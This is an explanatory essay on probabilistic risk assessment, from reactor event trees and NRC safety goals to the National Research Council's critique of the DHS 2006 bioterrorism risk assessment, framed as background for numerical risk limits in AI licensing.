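# Critiques of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism and nuclear sabotage, and what they mean for numerical risk limits in AI licensing

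## Probabilistic risk assessment and the change from accidents to attacks

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by listing sequences of events and multiplying their frequencies, conditional probabilities and consequences. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for nuclear power reactors, where the most important accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied the same method to bioterrorism. Specialists have argued since about whether the probabilities it needs are meaningful when the first event in the sequence is a person's decision. The same problem arises in licensing artificial intelligence. A licence for an AI system could depend on a numerical risk limit, a rule that permits an activity only if the estimated probability of a specified harm is below a set figure.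 If the harm is deliberate misuse, applying the limit requires a numerical estimate of what attackers will do.

### A reactor event tree

The basic tool is the event tree, a branching diagram in which each branch has a probability and each complete path is a scenario. In a hypothetical reactor, a fault interrupts normal cooling on average once every ten years. Either of two backup safety systems can keep the core cool on its own, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The event tree for this fault has three paths.

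| Path after the fault | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First system works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| First system fails, second works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both systems fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Only the bottom path damages the core, and it occurs about once in 100,000 years of operation. The analyst multiplies this frequency by the consequence to get the risk. If core damage at this plant would kill 50 people, the path contributes an average of 0.0005 deaths a year, and the analyst adds up the contributions from every path in the tree. Real trees have many more branches but the same form. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains that each probability along a path depends on everything that came before it, and that the probability of the scenario is the product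 of these probabilities. So the second 0.01 in the bottom row must be the probability that the second system fails given that the first has failed.

Engineers can check the inputs without waiting 100,000 years. A hundred reactors running for ten years make 1,000 reactor-years, and 100 cooling faults in that time would support the figure of 0.1. Operators regularly test their standby pumps by starting them, and 20 failures in 2,000 starts would support the 0.01. Where there are too few records, engineers use physical models, such as a model of how hot the fuel gets at a given flow of coolant. These methods work because analyzing the causes of failure does not change them; a valve, for example, corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone has published a study of it.

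However, this multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently. An earthquake, a flood or a maintenance error repeated on both systems can disable them together. Suppose that one in ten of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second. The probability that the second fails, given that the first has, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. The frequency of core damage rises about elevenfold, from 0.00001 to about 0.00011 a year, even though each system on its own is as reliable as before.

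According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an August 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ("the Commission"), the Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal in 1980 of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee thought a much lower frequency would be hard to demonstrate with high confidence because of earthquakes, other events that cause several failures together, and sabotage.

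### The 1986 safety goals

Once an estimate exists, a regulator can hold it against a figure. In August 1986 the Commission adopted two safety goals in words: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity. It attached a numerical objective for each of two kinds of death:

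- For an average person within one mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

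If other accidents kill four people in 10,000 each year, for example, the objective for prompt deaths is four in ten million. The Commission also asked its staff to examine a proposed guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The 1983 trial version had included a core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 a year, which the Commission dropped in 1986 and restored in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for accident prevention.

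The hypothetical reactor meets that benchmark by a factor of ten if its two safety systems fail independently, but narrowly misses it if one failure in ten has a common cause. The result therefore depends on an assumption about common causes that test records of the separate pumps cannot confirm.

The Commission has been cautious about using such comparisons. In 1990 it told its staff that uncertainties were still too large for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards, and that the safety goals should inform regulation in general rather than decide individual licences. Travers (2000), writing as the agency's executive director in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, described the goals as something to strive for and not as limits. The goals also exclude sabotage. So even in the field with the best failure records, the regulator that wrote the numbers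 did not make them risk limits in the strict sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history found the policy statement unchanged as of August 2025, but a presidential order of May 2025, described in the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, requires it to rewrite its regulations and guidance.

### Replacing the fault with a decision

Now put a person who may decide to attack where the cooling fault stood. The arithmetic looks the same, and analysts usually compress it into the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula:

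Risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequence of success

"Attack probability" here means the probability that someone attempts a given attack in a stated period, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If that probability is 0.02 a year, an attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, and a successful attack kills 400 people, the risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 400, or an average of two deaths a year.

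The other two factors can still be estimated partly with engineering methods. Defenders can stage exercises against mock attackers, test barriers and model the spread of a release. There is much less basis for estimating the probability of an attack. There are few or no records of the worst attacks, no physical law governs an attacker's choice, and the attacker can read the analysis or at least observe the site's defenses.

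With attacks, changing one factor can also change another. Suppose the defender adds a barrier that halves the chance of success, from 0.25 to 0.125. If the attack probability stays at 0.02, the formula now gives one death a year instead of two. But an attacker who notices the barrier may give up, which reduces the risk further than the formula shows, or may choose another site, which moves part of the risk there. Installing a better backup pump at a reactor doesn't raise this problem, because the pump doesn't make cooling faults rarer or move them to another plant. Shared causes of failure are also a greater problem with attacks, because a saboteur has every reason to look for them, while in accidents they arise by chance.

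An analyst can still draw the tree. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment assigned a probability to every decision by the attacker and the defender, but it is less clear what those probabilities refer to.

### Three meanings of attack probability

A figure such as 0.02 a year can be a long-run frequency, a degree of belief or the output of a model, and people who disagree about the figure often interpret it in different ways.

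**Long-run frequency.** Here 0.02 describes how often attacks of this type occur over many comparable sites and years: six attempts in 300 site-years, say. The reactor's 0.1 is a quantity of this sort. The 2006 assessment began its tree with one as well, a rate at which the analysts anticipated that terrorists would make attempts. (A rate and a probability differ slightly. At a rate of 0.02 a year the probability of at least one attempt within the year is 0.0198, and at low rates the gap hardly matters.)

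Past site-years are not comparable to current ones if the site has since doubled its guards or the group behind most of the attempts has broken up. For an attack that nobody has yet tried, the count is zero, which provides little information about the true rate, because 300 site-years without an attempt would be unsurprising whether that rate were 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000 per site-year.

**Degree of belief.** On this reading, 0.02 is a measure of how confident a defender is that the attack will happen, given what she knows. She thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of 50. Two intelligence officers with different files can arrive at 0.02 and 0.2 without either making an arithmetic error, and an intercepted message can change the figure overnight even though the attacker has changed nothing.

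Analysts get such numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from several specialists. Typically an organiser defines the event and the period exactly, tells the specialists what to assume about earlier branches of the tree, asks each for a probability or a range, and combines the answers. The structure makes the answers comparable and leaves a record that others can inspect, but it cannot supply evidence that the specialists lack. Conditioning each answer on everything earlier in the tree is also hard, and the National Research Council's review of the 2006 assessment called it a "daunting task" for any expert.

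The analyst can also calculate the attack probability with a model instead of asking someone to estimate it. She specifies what the attacker wants, what resources he has and what he can see of the defences, then works out which of his options serves him best. If she were certain of these inputs, each option would have a probability of zero or one. Since she is not, she repeats the calculation for many plausible sets of aims and resources. If the attack in question is the best option in 20 of 1,000 runs, its probability is 0.02, given that he attacks at all within the period.

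The National Research Council committee that reviewed the 2006 assessment favoured this meaning and wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts can produce that output in several ways. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* contrasts game theory, which most of the counterterrorism literature uses, with decision analysis, in which the defender must somehow judge how likely each of the adversary's actions is. It describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of the two that drops the standard assumption of common knowledge, under which both sides know the structure of the game and know that the other knows it.

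An analyst who models the attacker still needs degrees of belief about the attacker's aims, and these may be no better founded than degrees of belief about the attacker's acts. The advantage of the model is that the calculated figure changes when the defences change, whereas a count of past attacks stays the same and a specialist's single estimate changes only if someone asks the specialist again.

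### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

The three meanings rest on a distinction that reactor analysts had already drawn between chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). If the rate of cooling faults is known to be exactly 0.1 a year, a given decade still has about a 37 percent chance of passing without a fault and about an 8 percent chance of bringing three or more. No amount of study removes this chance variation. If instead the only record is one fault in ten reactor-years, the true rate could be 0.03 or 0.3, and further years of operation will reduce this lack of knowledge.

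The mix of chance and ignorance is different for attacks. If a group has already settled on a target and a date, whether it will try depends little on chance. The defender's 0.02 then almost entirely reflects her ignorance of plans the attackers already know. More observation helps her less than it helps the reactor analyst, because the attackers can change their plans after she has learned them.

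Lack of knowledge also takes several forms, and Travers listed uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness. In the invented reactor, these would mean a wrong value for the 0.01, a wrong account of how the core heats up, and an accident path that the analyst never drew. A missing path is a nuisance in accident analysis but more serious when there is an attacker, because the attacker gains by finding whatever the defender left off the tree.

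### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 2004 directive

Before October 1975 regulators had no method for estimating reactor risk in numbers. They assumed pessimistic conditions and required plants to cope with a set of hypothetical accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Commission published that month, supplied the method. For some years, though, licensing reviewers used probabilities only for special questions such as nearby aircraft, tornadoes and floods. That changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both major investigations of the accident urged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the Commission recounted in the Federal Register (1995). The safety goals followed in 1986 and an improved study of five plants in 1991. In 1995 the Commission adopted a general policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more, as far as methods and data would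 support it.

Anthrax letters followed the attacks of September 2001, and by April 2004 the federal government had put more than $10 billion into biological defence since 2001, according to the White House's *President Bush Signs Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004). On 28 April the administration released the public text of a presidential directive, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), which called for "periodic assessments of the evolving biological weapons threat" and made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for them.

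That text does not say how often the assessment must be done. California Healthline's *Bush Administration Releases Unclassified Version of Bioterrorism Preparedness Directive* reported at the time that there would be a national risk assessment every two years, and *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) also describes the directive as requiring one every two years. The two-year interval may come from the directive's classified version, which gives departments specific instructions. The Department took its method from reactor safety, and it credited the Commission's five-plant study of 1991 as a basis for the assessment it completed in 2006.

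## The 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment and the National Academies' review

The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Academies to review the method of its 2006 bioterrorism assessment. A committee of the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, first met in August 2006. Its interim report that November was mostly favourable, but in the *Summary* of its 2008 final report, the committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the Department had corrected the assessment's deficiencies.

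The Department had received a draft in January 2008 for a security check. In a long reply, DHS (2008) argued that the committee had misunderstood the analysis and had found only one real mathematical error. The assessment is classified, and according to the Department, even the Academies' peer reviewers could not read it. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct what the analysts did from the conflicting accounts of the committee and the Department.

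### How the assessment ranked 28 agents

The Department's government customers wanted biological agents grouped by priority, so the main product was a chart that ranked 28 agents by expected deaths. The chart was based on an event tree with 17 stages, which followed an attack from a group's first preparations until the authorities detected it. The attacker made a choice at 12 of the stages, such as the type of target, and the defender could stop the plot or detect the attack at the other five.

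As the National Research Council described it, the analysts ran the tree for one agent at a time:

1. Specialists gave a probability for each branch, and the analysts turned the answer into a distribution. In place of 0.3, say, the computer held a spread of values with a mean of 0.3.
2. The computer drew one value from every distribution, which fixed one complete tree, and repeated this 500 times. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each distribution into 500 equally likely slices and draws once from each.
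3. For each tree it multiplied the probabilities along every path and combined the result with a distribution of deaths, which came from separate models of release and disease.
4. The 500 trees gave 500 estimates of the agent's expected deaths. The chart showed their mean, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a band around it.
5. The analysts weighted each agent by the probability that attackers would select it, added up the risks of all 28 and divided every figure by the total, so that the means summed to 1.

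In briefing slides attached to its reply, DHS (2008) counted more than 3,000 distributions in the sampling. The largest agent tree in the 2006 report had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion, given the agent, and killed tens of thousands of people. At that probability, a scenario with 30,000 deaths adds 0.000003 expected deaths.

The analysts used historical records and intelligence to estimate the first stage, the rate at which four types of group begin preparing an attack. Specialists supplied much of the remaining input, and in 2006 most of them worked for Battelle, the contractor that did the calculations.

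### The attacker's choices as chance events

The committee's main objection concerned the 12 stages at which the attacker chooses. In an event tree, the attacker's options have probabilities set in advance, whereas in a decision tree the attacker takes whichever option serves him best. One of Battelle's slides used the two terms as synonyms, which the committee took as confusion about a fundamental distinction.

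The committee considered what would happen if scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less harmful than anyone had believed. The analysts would revise the estimated deaths at the end of each path, but they would not change the probability that attackers choose the agent or the probabilities of the government's own responses.

This matters most when officials use the tree to choose a defence. Suppose attackers choose agent X with probability 0.7 and agent Y with probability 0.3, and that an attack with X kills 1,000 people and an attack with Y kills 600. An attack then kills 880 people on average. Now suppose a new treatment cuts deaths from an attack with X to 100. If the probabilities in the tree stay the same, expected deaths are 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 600, or 250, a fall of 72 percent. But if the attackers learn of the treatment and all switch to Y, an attack kills 600 people, a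 fall of only 32 percent, which is less than half the benefit calculated from the tree.

DHS replied that intelligence analysts had already allowed for the attackers' reasoning. It said the analysts considered what attackers want when judging how likely a choice was, and had real though incomplete information about how attackers behave. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock argued at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could do this. The draft, as DHS quotes it, said that the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries". The National Research Council's published chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, says more mildly that the assessment "does not properly model" them.

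The Department is right that experts can consider an intelligent adversary's choices when they estimate a probability, but it is less clear how far they did so here. According to the DHS slides, intelligence specialists made a "coarse ranking" of how likely attackers were to select each agent, based primarily on familiarity. Battelle separately scored the agents on properties that included lethality. The selection probability was the ranking raised to the power 0.6 times the score raised to the power 0.4. More lethal agents scored higher, so the committee went too far when it wrote that the probabilities were independent of an attack's potential consequences. But a fixed formula for combining familiarity with lethality does little to predict what a particular attacker would do.

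The reply also does not address the treatment example. The specialists' numbers reflected the defences of 2006, so someone would have to question the specialists again about every measure under consideration and every branch it might affect.

The risk rankings depended heavily on specialists' judgements about which agents attackers would pick. The National Research Council noted that three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80 percent of the selection probability. Its committee wanted the Department to print each agent's selection probability beside its risk, so that readers could see whether an agent ranked high because it would kill many people or because specialists expected attackers to pick it.

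DHS was more convincing when it criticised the committee's three alternative models, in which the attacker generally looks for the most damaging option. It objected that terrorists do not know which option that is, since even the government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences attackers expect, which nobody has. This is a serious problem for the committee's alternatives, but it does not make fixed probabilities more accurate.

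### Dividing by an unpublished total

The last step of the calculation divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, which removed the units. For example, three agents with risks of 60, 30 and 10 expected deaths a year would have published figures of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent to a third, the risks would fall to 20, 10 and 3.3, but the published figures would stay the same. The committee used a threefold reduction of this kind to show that a great improvement in the country's defences would not have changed any of the assessment's results.

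The figures can also mislead about individual agents. If a vaccine halves only the first risk, the shares become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The second agent then appears more dangerous, although its risk has not changed.

The committee complained that DHS had never specified the normalising constant, the total by which it divided, and that the essential details were missing from all the documentation. DHS answered that the 2006 report did explain the procedure, that staff had explained it again in August 2006, and that the White House staff who used the results had said they wanted relative risk. It added that removing the normalisation would be a "push of a button".

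The Department is right that a reader of its report could learn that each risk had been divided by the total mean risk. But the report did not give that total, so nobody could recover the expected deaths, check them against other evidence or judge whether a countermeasure was worth its cost. Secrecy does not explain the omission, because the committee pointed out that the figures would have been classified either way. If restoring the units took only the push of a button, the Department could have satisfied both its customers and its critics by printing one normalized chart and one in the original units.

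DHS also released emails in which Pollock helped its contractor improve the measure of relative risk. The 2006 method divided each agent's risk by the average total over all 500 trees, so an agent's upper percentile could exceed 1, which is impossible for a share. The better method was to calculate each agent's share within each tree and then take percentiles of those shares. The Department was surprised that a committee with Pollock on it then condemned relative risk altogether. In his email, however, Pollock had set aside the question of whether to report relative figures at all ("whether advisable or not -- but that's another issue"), so helping with the calculation did not commit him to the view that relative figures were enough.

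A share cannot be compared with a numerical risk limit, which is expressed as an absolute probability or an expected number of deaths. The committee's version would not have produced an annual figure either. The committee advised the Department to delete the first stage of the tree, the rate at which groups begin attacks, as a "distracting embellishment". Without that stage, the output is a conditional risk, the expected harm if somebody attacks. That may be enough for choosing between defences, but a regulator cannot use it alone to estimate how likely the harm is in a given year.

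### Counting repeated attacks

Stage 16 of the tree allowed a group that had succeeded once to attack again. If each further attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the group continues until it fails, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). The 2006 report printed a different formula, 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)². The committee showed that this was wrong by setting *p* to 1, which means the attackers never fail and the expected number should be infinite, but the formula gives 1.25. Battelle then sent a second version, 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which is also wrong.

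| Chance of each further success | Printed formula | Second formula | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 2.27 |
| 0.64 | 1.24 | 5.94 | 2.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 91 | 10 |

The bottom row is the committee's illustration, and the committee stated that 0.9 was not a value from the assessment. The other two rows use DHS's actual averages, 0.56 for production abroad and 0.64 for production in the United States. DHS explained that the printed formula was a typing error and that no calculation had used it. The calculations used the second formula, which DHS admitted was a mistake. At the average values, the second formula overstated the number of attacks by factors of 1.71 and 2.14, much less than the tenfold errors in the committee's example.

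DHS's 2008 reply went too far in claiming that the error had no impact on the assessment because it multiplied every agent's risk alike and dropped out when the analysts divided by the total. The factors for domestic and foreign production differ by 25 percent, so the error cancels only if every agent's risk is split between the two in the same proportion. The error also inflated only the paths on which a group attacks more than once, and in the tree, whether a group did so depended on its type. If one agent's risk came mainly from groups that strike once and another's from groups that strike repeatedly, the error could have doubled the second relative to the first. The overstatement also grows quickly with *p*. It is a factor of 4.2 when *p* is 0.8, and some of the 500 sampled trees may have had above-average values of *p*.

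The Department's engineers had been more careful in May 2007, when they wrote that the error was "not expected to have changed the agent ranking". They were probably right, because the chart had a logarithmic scale and a factor of two matters little where the uncertainty bands are wide. But the error was nearly harmless only because the Department did not report absolute risk. If it had reported expected deaths, as the committee wanted, the figures would have been too high by up to a factor of about two.

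One of the committee's two further complaints about this stage was that the model gave later attacks the same chance of success as the first, although the whole country would be on alert by then. This was incorrect, because the analysts had multiplied the chance of slipping past each of three interdiction points by 0.9 after the first attack, which cuts the overall chance of success by 27 percent. That reduction may be too small, and the committee's broader point, that any detected attack would make nearly every probability in the tree out of date, is hard to dispute.

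The committee's other complaint concerned the spread of outcomes. Suppose an attack kills either nobody or 100 people, with equal probability. Two independent attacks then kill 0, 100 or 200 people, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Doubling the deaths from a single attack gives 0 or 200 with equal probability, which has the same mean but too wide a spread. The committee thought the analysts had multiplied consequences in this way. DHS replied that they had multiplied the frequency of attacks and left the deaths per attack alone. That convention is legitimate if readers understand that the resulting curve describes single attacks, not the total deaths from a campaign.

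### Distributions over probabilities

The assessment entered the specialists' answers into the tree as distributions, which the committee considered a waste of effort. The committee showed that only the mean of each distribution is needed to calculate the average risk.

A path might have two uncertain branches, the first with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3 and the second with a probability of 0.2 or 0.6, with each value equally likely. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability of the path is 0.02, 0.06, 0.06 or 0.18, which averages 0.08. Multiplying the two means, 0.2 × 0.4, gives the same result. This holds for any number of independent branches, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

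The shortcut relies on the branches being independent. If both are low together or high together, the path has a probability of 0.02 or 0.18, with an average of 0.10, and the shortcut gives a figure that is a fifth too low. The computer drew the branch probabilities independently, so the shortcut was exact for the assessment as DHS had built it, and DHS accepted the mathematics. Uncertainties about real attackers are unlikely to be independent. If a group is more competent than the specialists suppose, it will probably do better than they expect at several stages, and the averages in the assessment would then have been too low.

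The shortcut of multiplying means discards the uncertainty band around the average. In the example, it gives only 0.08 for the probability of the path, which could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18. The committee argued that this was no loss, because no analysis in the 2006 assessment made meaningful use of the extra information. DHS replied that the first figure in its results chapter was a family of risk curves showing this uncertainty, and that 83 pages of analysis of individual agents relied on such curves. DHS also used the bands to determine which agents it could say differed in risk, and so how to sort them into tiers. DHS has the stronger argument, because by the committee's own description the main chart showed 5th and 95th percentiles, which the committee's recommendation would have removed.

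However, the bands were less informative than DHS suggested. In one attachment, DHS described the specialists' distributions as typically "quite wide, revealing significant uncertainty". But its engineers explained in the same attachment that the specialists had rarely supplied enough information to set the spread. When they had not, the analysts made each distribution as wide as possible while keeping a single peak. Much of the width on the chart therefore came from this rule. DHS also left uncertainty about the consequences out of the bands because of the computing time it would have required.

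The Department rebutted two smaller criticisms. The committee believed that the analysts had drawn the probabilities of competing branches without requiring them to sum to 1, but the analysts had met this requirement by turning each choice into a series of yes-or-no questions. With four options at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of a yes to the first question is 0.4. Each later question is asked only if the previous answers were no, so the probability of a yes is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for the second and 0.2/0.3 for the third. Whatever values the computer draws for these three probabilities, the resulting probabilities of the four options sum to 1. The committee also doubted that Latin hypercube sampling had improved the estimates. The Department showed that the method does not bias them, but conceded that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough to make them more precise.

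### Disease models and the missing data

For contagious agents, the Department used a model in which people move through four states: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The committee found the model more detailed than existing data could support for any pathogen on the list, and called the precision of its results "illusory".

DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. In February 2007 the committee had asked to see plans for the 2008 assessment, which would extend this type of model to every agent. The 2006 assessment had used it for only six of the 28 agents. DHS also traced several passages of the draft to an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had heard part of the presentation on those plans, and complained that the committee had used his words without credit.

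The criticism was a weak reason to discard the 2006 results, since it did not apply to 22 of the agents, but it was a strong warning about the 2008 assessment. In an email that DHS published with its reply, Lipsitch recalled that leading modellers had disagreed for years about how a smallpox outbreak would respond to vaccination, although smallpox is better documented than nearly any other agent on the list. He thought specialists could not give sensible values for dozens of parameters for the other agents, and that the model's complexity would make mistakes hard to notice.

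Lipsitch believed he had already seen one in the demonstration, where the total number of infections stayed near 1.4 times the initial number, however large that was. This happens when each case infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak dies out by itself, but the presenters insisted that each case infected more than one. Lipsitch proposed that experts spend a day on each agent and assign probabilities to just three outcomes: the outbreak stays near its initial size, it grows but reaches only a small part of the population, or it reaches a large part. He also warned that varying the parameters inside one fixed model can greatly understate the real uncertainty, because the model's structure may be wrong. The same problem applies to the 500 sampled trees, which all had the same 17 stages in the same order.

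### From "adequate but incomplete" to unusable

The Department's most pointed complaint was that the committee had been inconsistent. In its interim report, the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" and mostly in line with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, but in its final report it told officials not to use the method. The committee explained that it had received the full 2006 report only after issuing its interim report.

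According to DHS, security records show that copies of the assessment went to the committee's chairman, one other member and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006. DHS said this was at least three months before the interim report, which it dated to early 2007. But the committee had issued that report electronically in November 2006, so the gap was about a month. The chairman could still have read the assessment first. The two most important criticisms did not depend on whether he had, because the interim report had already called for better analysis of intelligent adversaries and the August briefings had covered normalisation.

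So new information does not fully explain why the committee changed its mind. That is embarrassing for the committee, but it has little bearing on which verdict was correct. An event tree that keeps the probabilities assigned to the attacker fixed when defences change has the same flaw whether reviewers call it incomplete or unusable.

DHS also pointed to a second analysis, which the committee had dismissed in three sentences. DHS analysts had scored the agents on several criteria and combined the scores, and this simpler method confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the event tree's prioritisation. The agreement suggests that the tree contained no gross arithmetic error, since one would probably have shown up. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because two methods that rely on similar judgements about the same agents can share the same mistakes. If a simple scoring exercise can reproduce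 that much of the prioritisation, the tree's 17 stages and thousands of distributions added rather little, which supports one of the committee's own complaints.

Finally, the Department objected that over a third of the 13 recommendations dealt with the scope of the work, which the White House had set. One example was the advice to count economic and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness. Another came from the National Research Council's *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, which lists five elements of a risk analysis and finds problem formulation and risk assessment in the 2006 work, but not risk perception, risk communication or risk management.

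This is a fair defence of the analysts, but under the 2004 presidential directive the assessments were meant to guide investment, and a ranking of agents does that badly. Suppose the top agent carries 25 percent of the risk and ten lower-ranked agents carry 3 percent each. A measure that halves the risk from the top agent removes 12.5 percent of the total. A measure that halves the risk from all ten lower-ranked agents removes 15 percent, but a reader who starts at the top of the list may never consider it.

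### What followed

The 2008 assessment kept the event tree. DHS had told the committee in February 2007 that it could not take another approach because of its budget, schedule and presidential requirements, though it agreed that alternatives deserved study later. DHS improved the expert elicitation. A working group of senior intelligence officials would assign the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. Specialists would meet at least twice, a week or two apart, see their answers plotted as they gave them, and have a chance to revise them. Intelligence analysts estimated the number of repeated attacks directly, which replaced the faulty formula. DHS also added indirect economic losses and adopted Pollock's way of calculating shares.

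The version proposed for 2008 still used relative risk and distributions over probabilities, and the attackers' choices were still inputs. The committee had been briefed on some of these plans before it finished its review, and its recommendation against using the method also applied to this version. Meanwhile, a 2007 presidential directive had widened the task by requiring a single assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by June 2008, with an update at least every two years.

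In 2010 a different National Research Council committee published *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, which covered the whole Department. The committee considered it sensible to divide terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but not adequate to calculate the risk by multiplying the three, because in terrorism each depends on the others. It also found that, except for natural disaster analysis, none of the Department's risk analysis methods were yet adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity and reliability had not been tested.

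The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether anyone used the results. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that the risk assessments had directly informed two of the 12 Department plans it identified for responding to such attacks. For seven others, officials told the auditors that the assessments had served as background but could not document how. The Department had not used them for the remaining three. The auditors recommended that the Department write more specific guidance on when and how its planners should use the assessments.

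## The case for estimating the probability of an attack

The Academies committee wanted DHS to derive attack probabilities from a model of the attacker. DHS had taken them largely from specialists, a practice that Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) later defended in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accept that event trees have limits and that game theory and other tools may help, but they reject the view that experts' probabilities are unsuitable for representing terrorists' decisions. Steven Bennett had managed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS, so the article partly defends his own work, though its main claim is modest.

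### Probabilities conditional on present knowledge

The authors treat every probability as a degree of belief. They quote the risk analyst George Apostolakis, who held that "there is only one kind of uncertainty" and that the usual distinctions between types of probability are a convenience. On this view, an engineer's estimate of 0.01 for a pump failure and an intelligence analyst's estimate of 0.02 for an attack differ only in the evidence behind them.

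Every such figure is also conditional on what the person giving it knows. For an attack, that includes the defences now in place and what terrorists currently want and can do. Ezell and his co-authors call this a baseline. They concede that its conditions are harder to spell out than those of an engineering study, but they see no fundamental difference between the two kinds of analysis.

Like DHS in its reply, they argue that intelligence agencies have real but incomplete evidence about attackers, and that a model that derives the attack from assumed objectives may leave that evidence out. Given an attack probability, the analyst can calculate expected consequences, which the authors call a useful "first-order indicator" of risk, and can value a security measure by how much it reduces them.

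Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the attack probability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate, but they find relative probabilities easier to obtain than absolute ones. An expert who cannot say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be confident that an attack with stolen medical radiation sources is more likely than one with an improvised nuclear bomb, because the bomb is much harder to make.

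One objection to estimating the probability of an attack is that intelligence is too patchy to support a number. Proponents answer that governments act on this intelligence anyway, and that readers misunderstand the words used to express it. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had written the estimate with him what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

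The story is a good argument for writing numbers down, since the phrase had hidden a disagreement even from the people who signed the document. But it gives little reason to trust the numbers themselves, because the authors had worked on the same document and their estimates still differed by a factor of four. The fact that no attack came doesn't show which of them had judged the odds well.

A second objection is that attackers adapt. Ezell and colleagues accept much of what the committee wanted on this point, writing that analysts must reassess the probabilities once the defender adds a measure. They cite a study of systems to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, in which von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan allowed for a strong deterrent effect. But Ezell and colleagues add that a defender can seldom tell whether attackers have noticed a new measure or changed their plans because of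 it, so officials should see the revised risk beside the baseline. If the baseline probability is 0.02 a year and it falls to 0.005 for attackers who notice the measure, officials have to judge which of two figures applies when they differ by a factor of four.

Analysts can question the specialists again about a handful of options, but ten proposed measures can be combined in 1,024 ways. Assessing that many combinations requires a rule for how attackers' choices respond to defences, which the committee had asked for.

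### The poll of seven experts

DHS had sought outside support before the article appeared. It commissioned a technical note from Ezell, then an Army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California. It also had specialists in risk and decision analysis polled on the issues. Ezell and von Winterfeldt reported the results to the president of the National Academies in a letter dated 21 May 2008, which DHS attached to its reply.

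The seven experts were Vicki Bier, John Garrick, Yacov Haimes, Ralph Keeney, Robin Keller, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Henry Willis. The letter does not reproduce the questions, but it reports their views on the note's basic conclusions that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful tools for analysing terrorism risk. Garrick, Keeney, Keller, Paté-Cornell and Willis agreed. Bier and Haimes had reservations about using probabilistic risk assessment alone and wanted to supplement it with other approaches.

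The poll is weaker evidence than its five-to-two count suggests. Some of the seven did not know the bioterrorism assessment, so they answered about the method in general. The note also defined the method broadly enough to include decision trees, which the committee recommended, so an expert could endorse the note and still agree with most of the committee's criticism. Bier and Haimes's reservations are close to the wording of the committee's draft, which objected to the "exclusive use" of subjective probabilities for terrorists' decisions.

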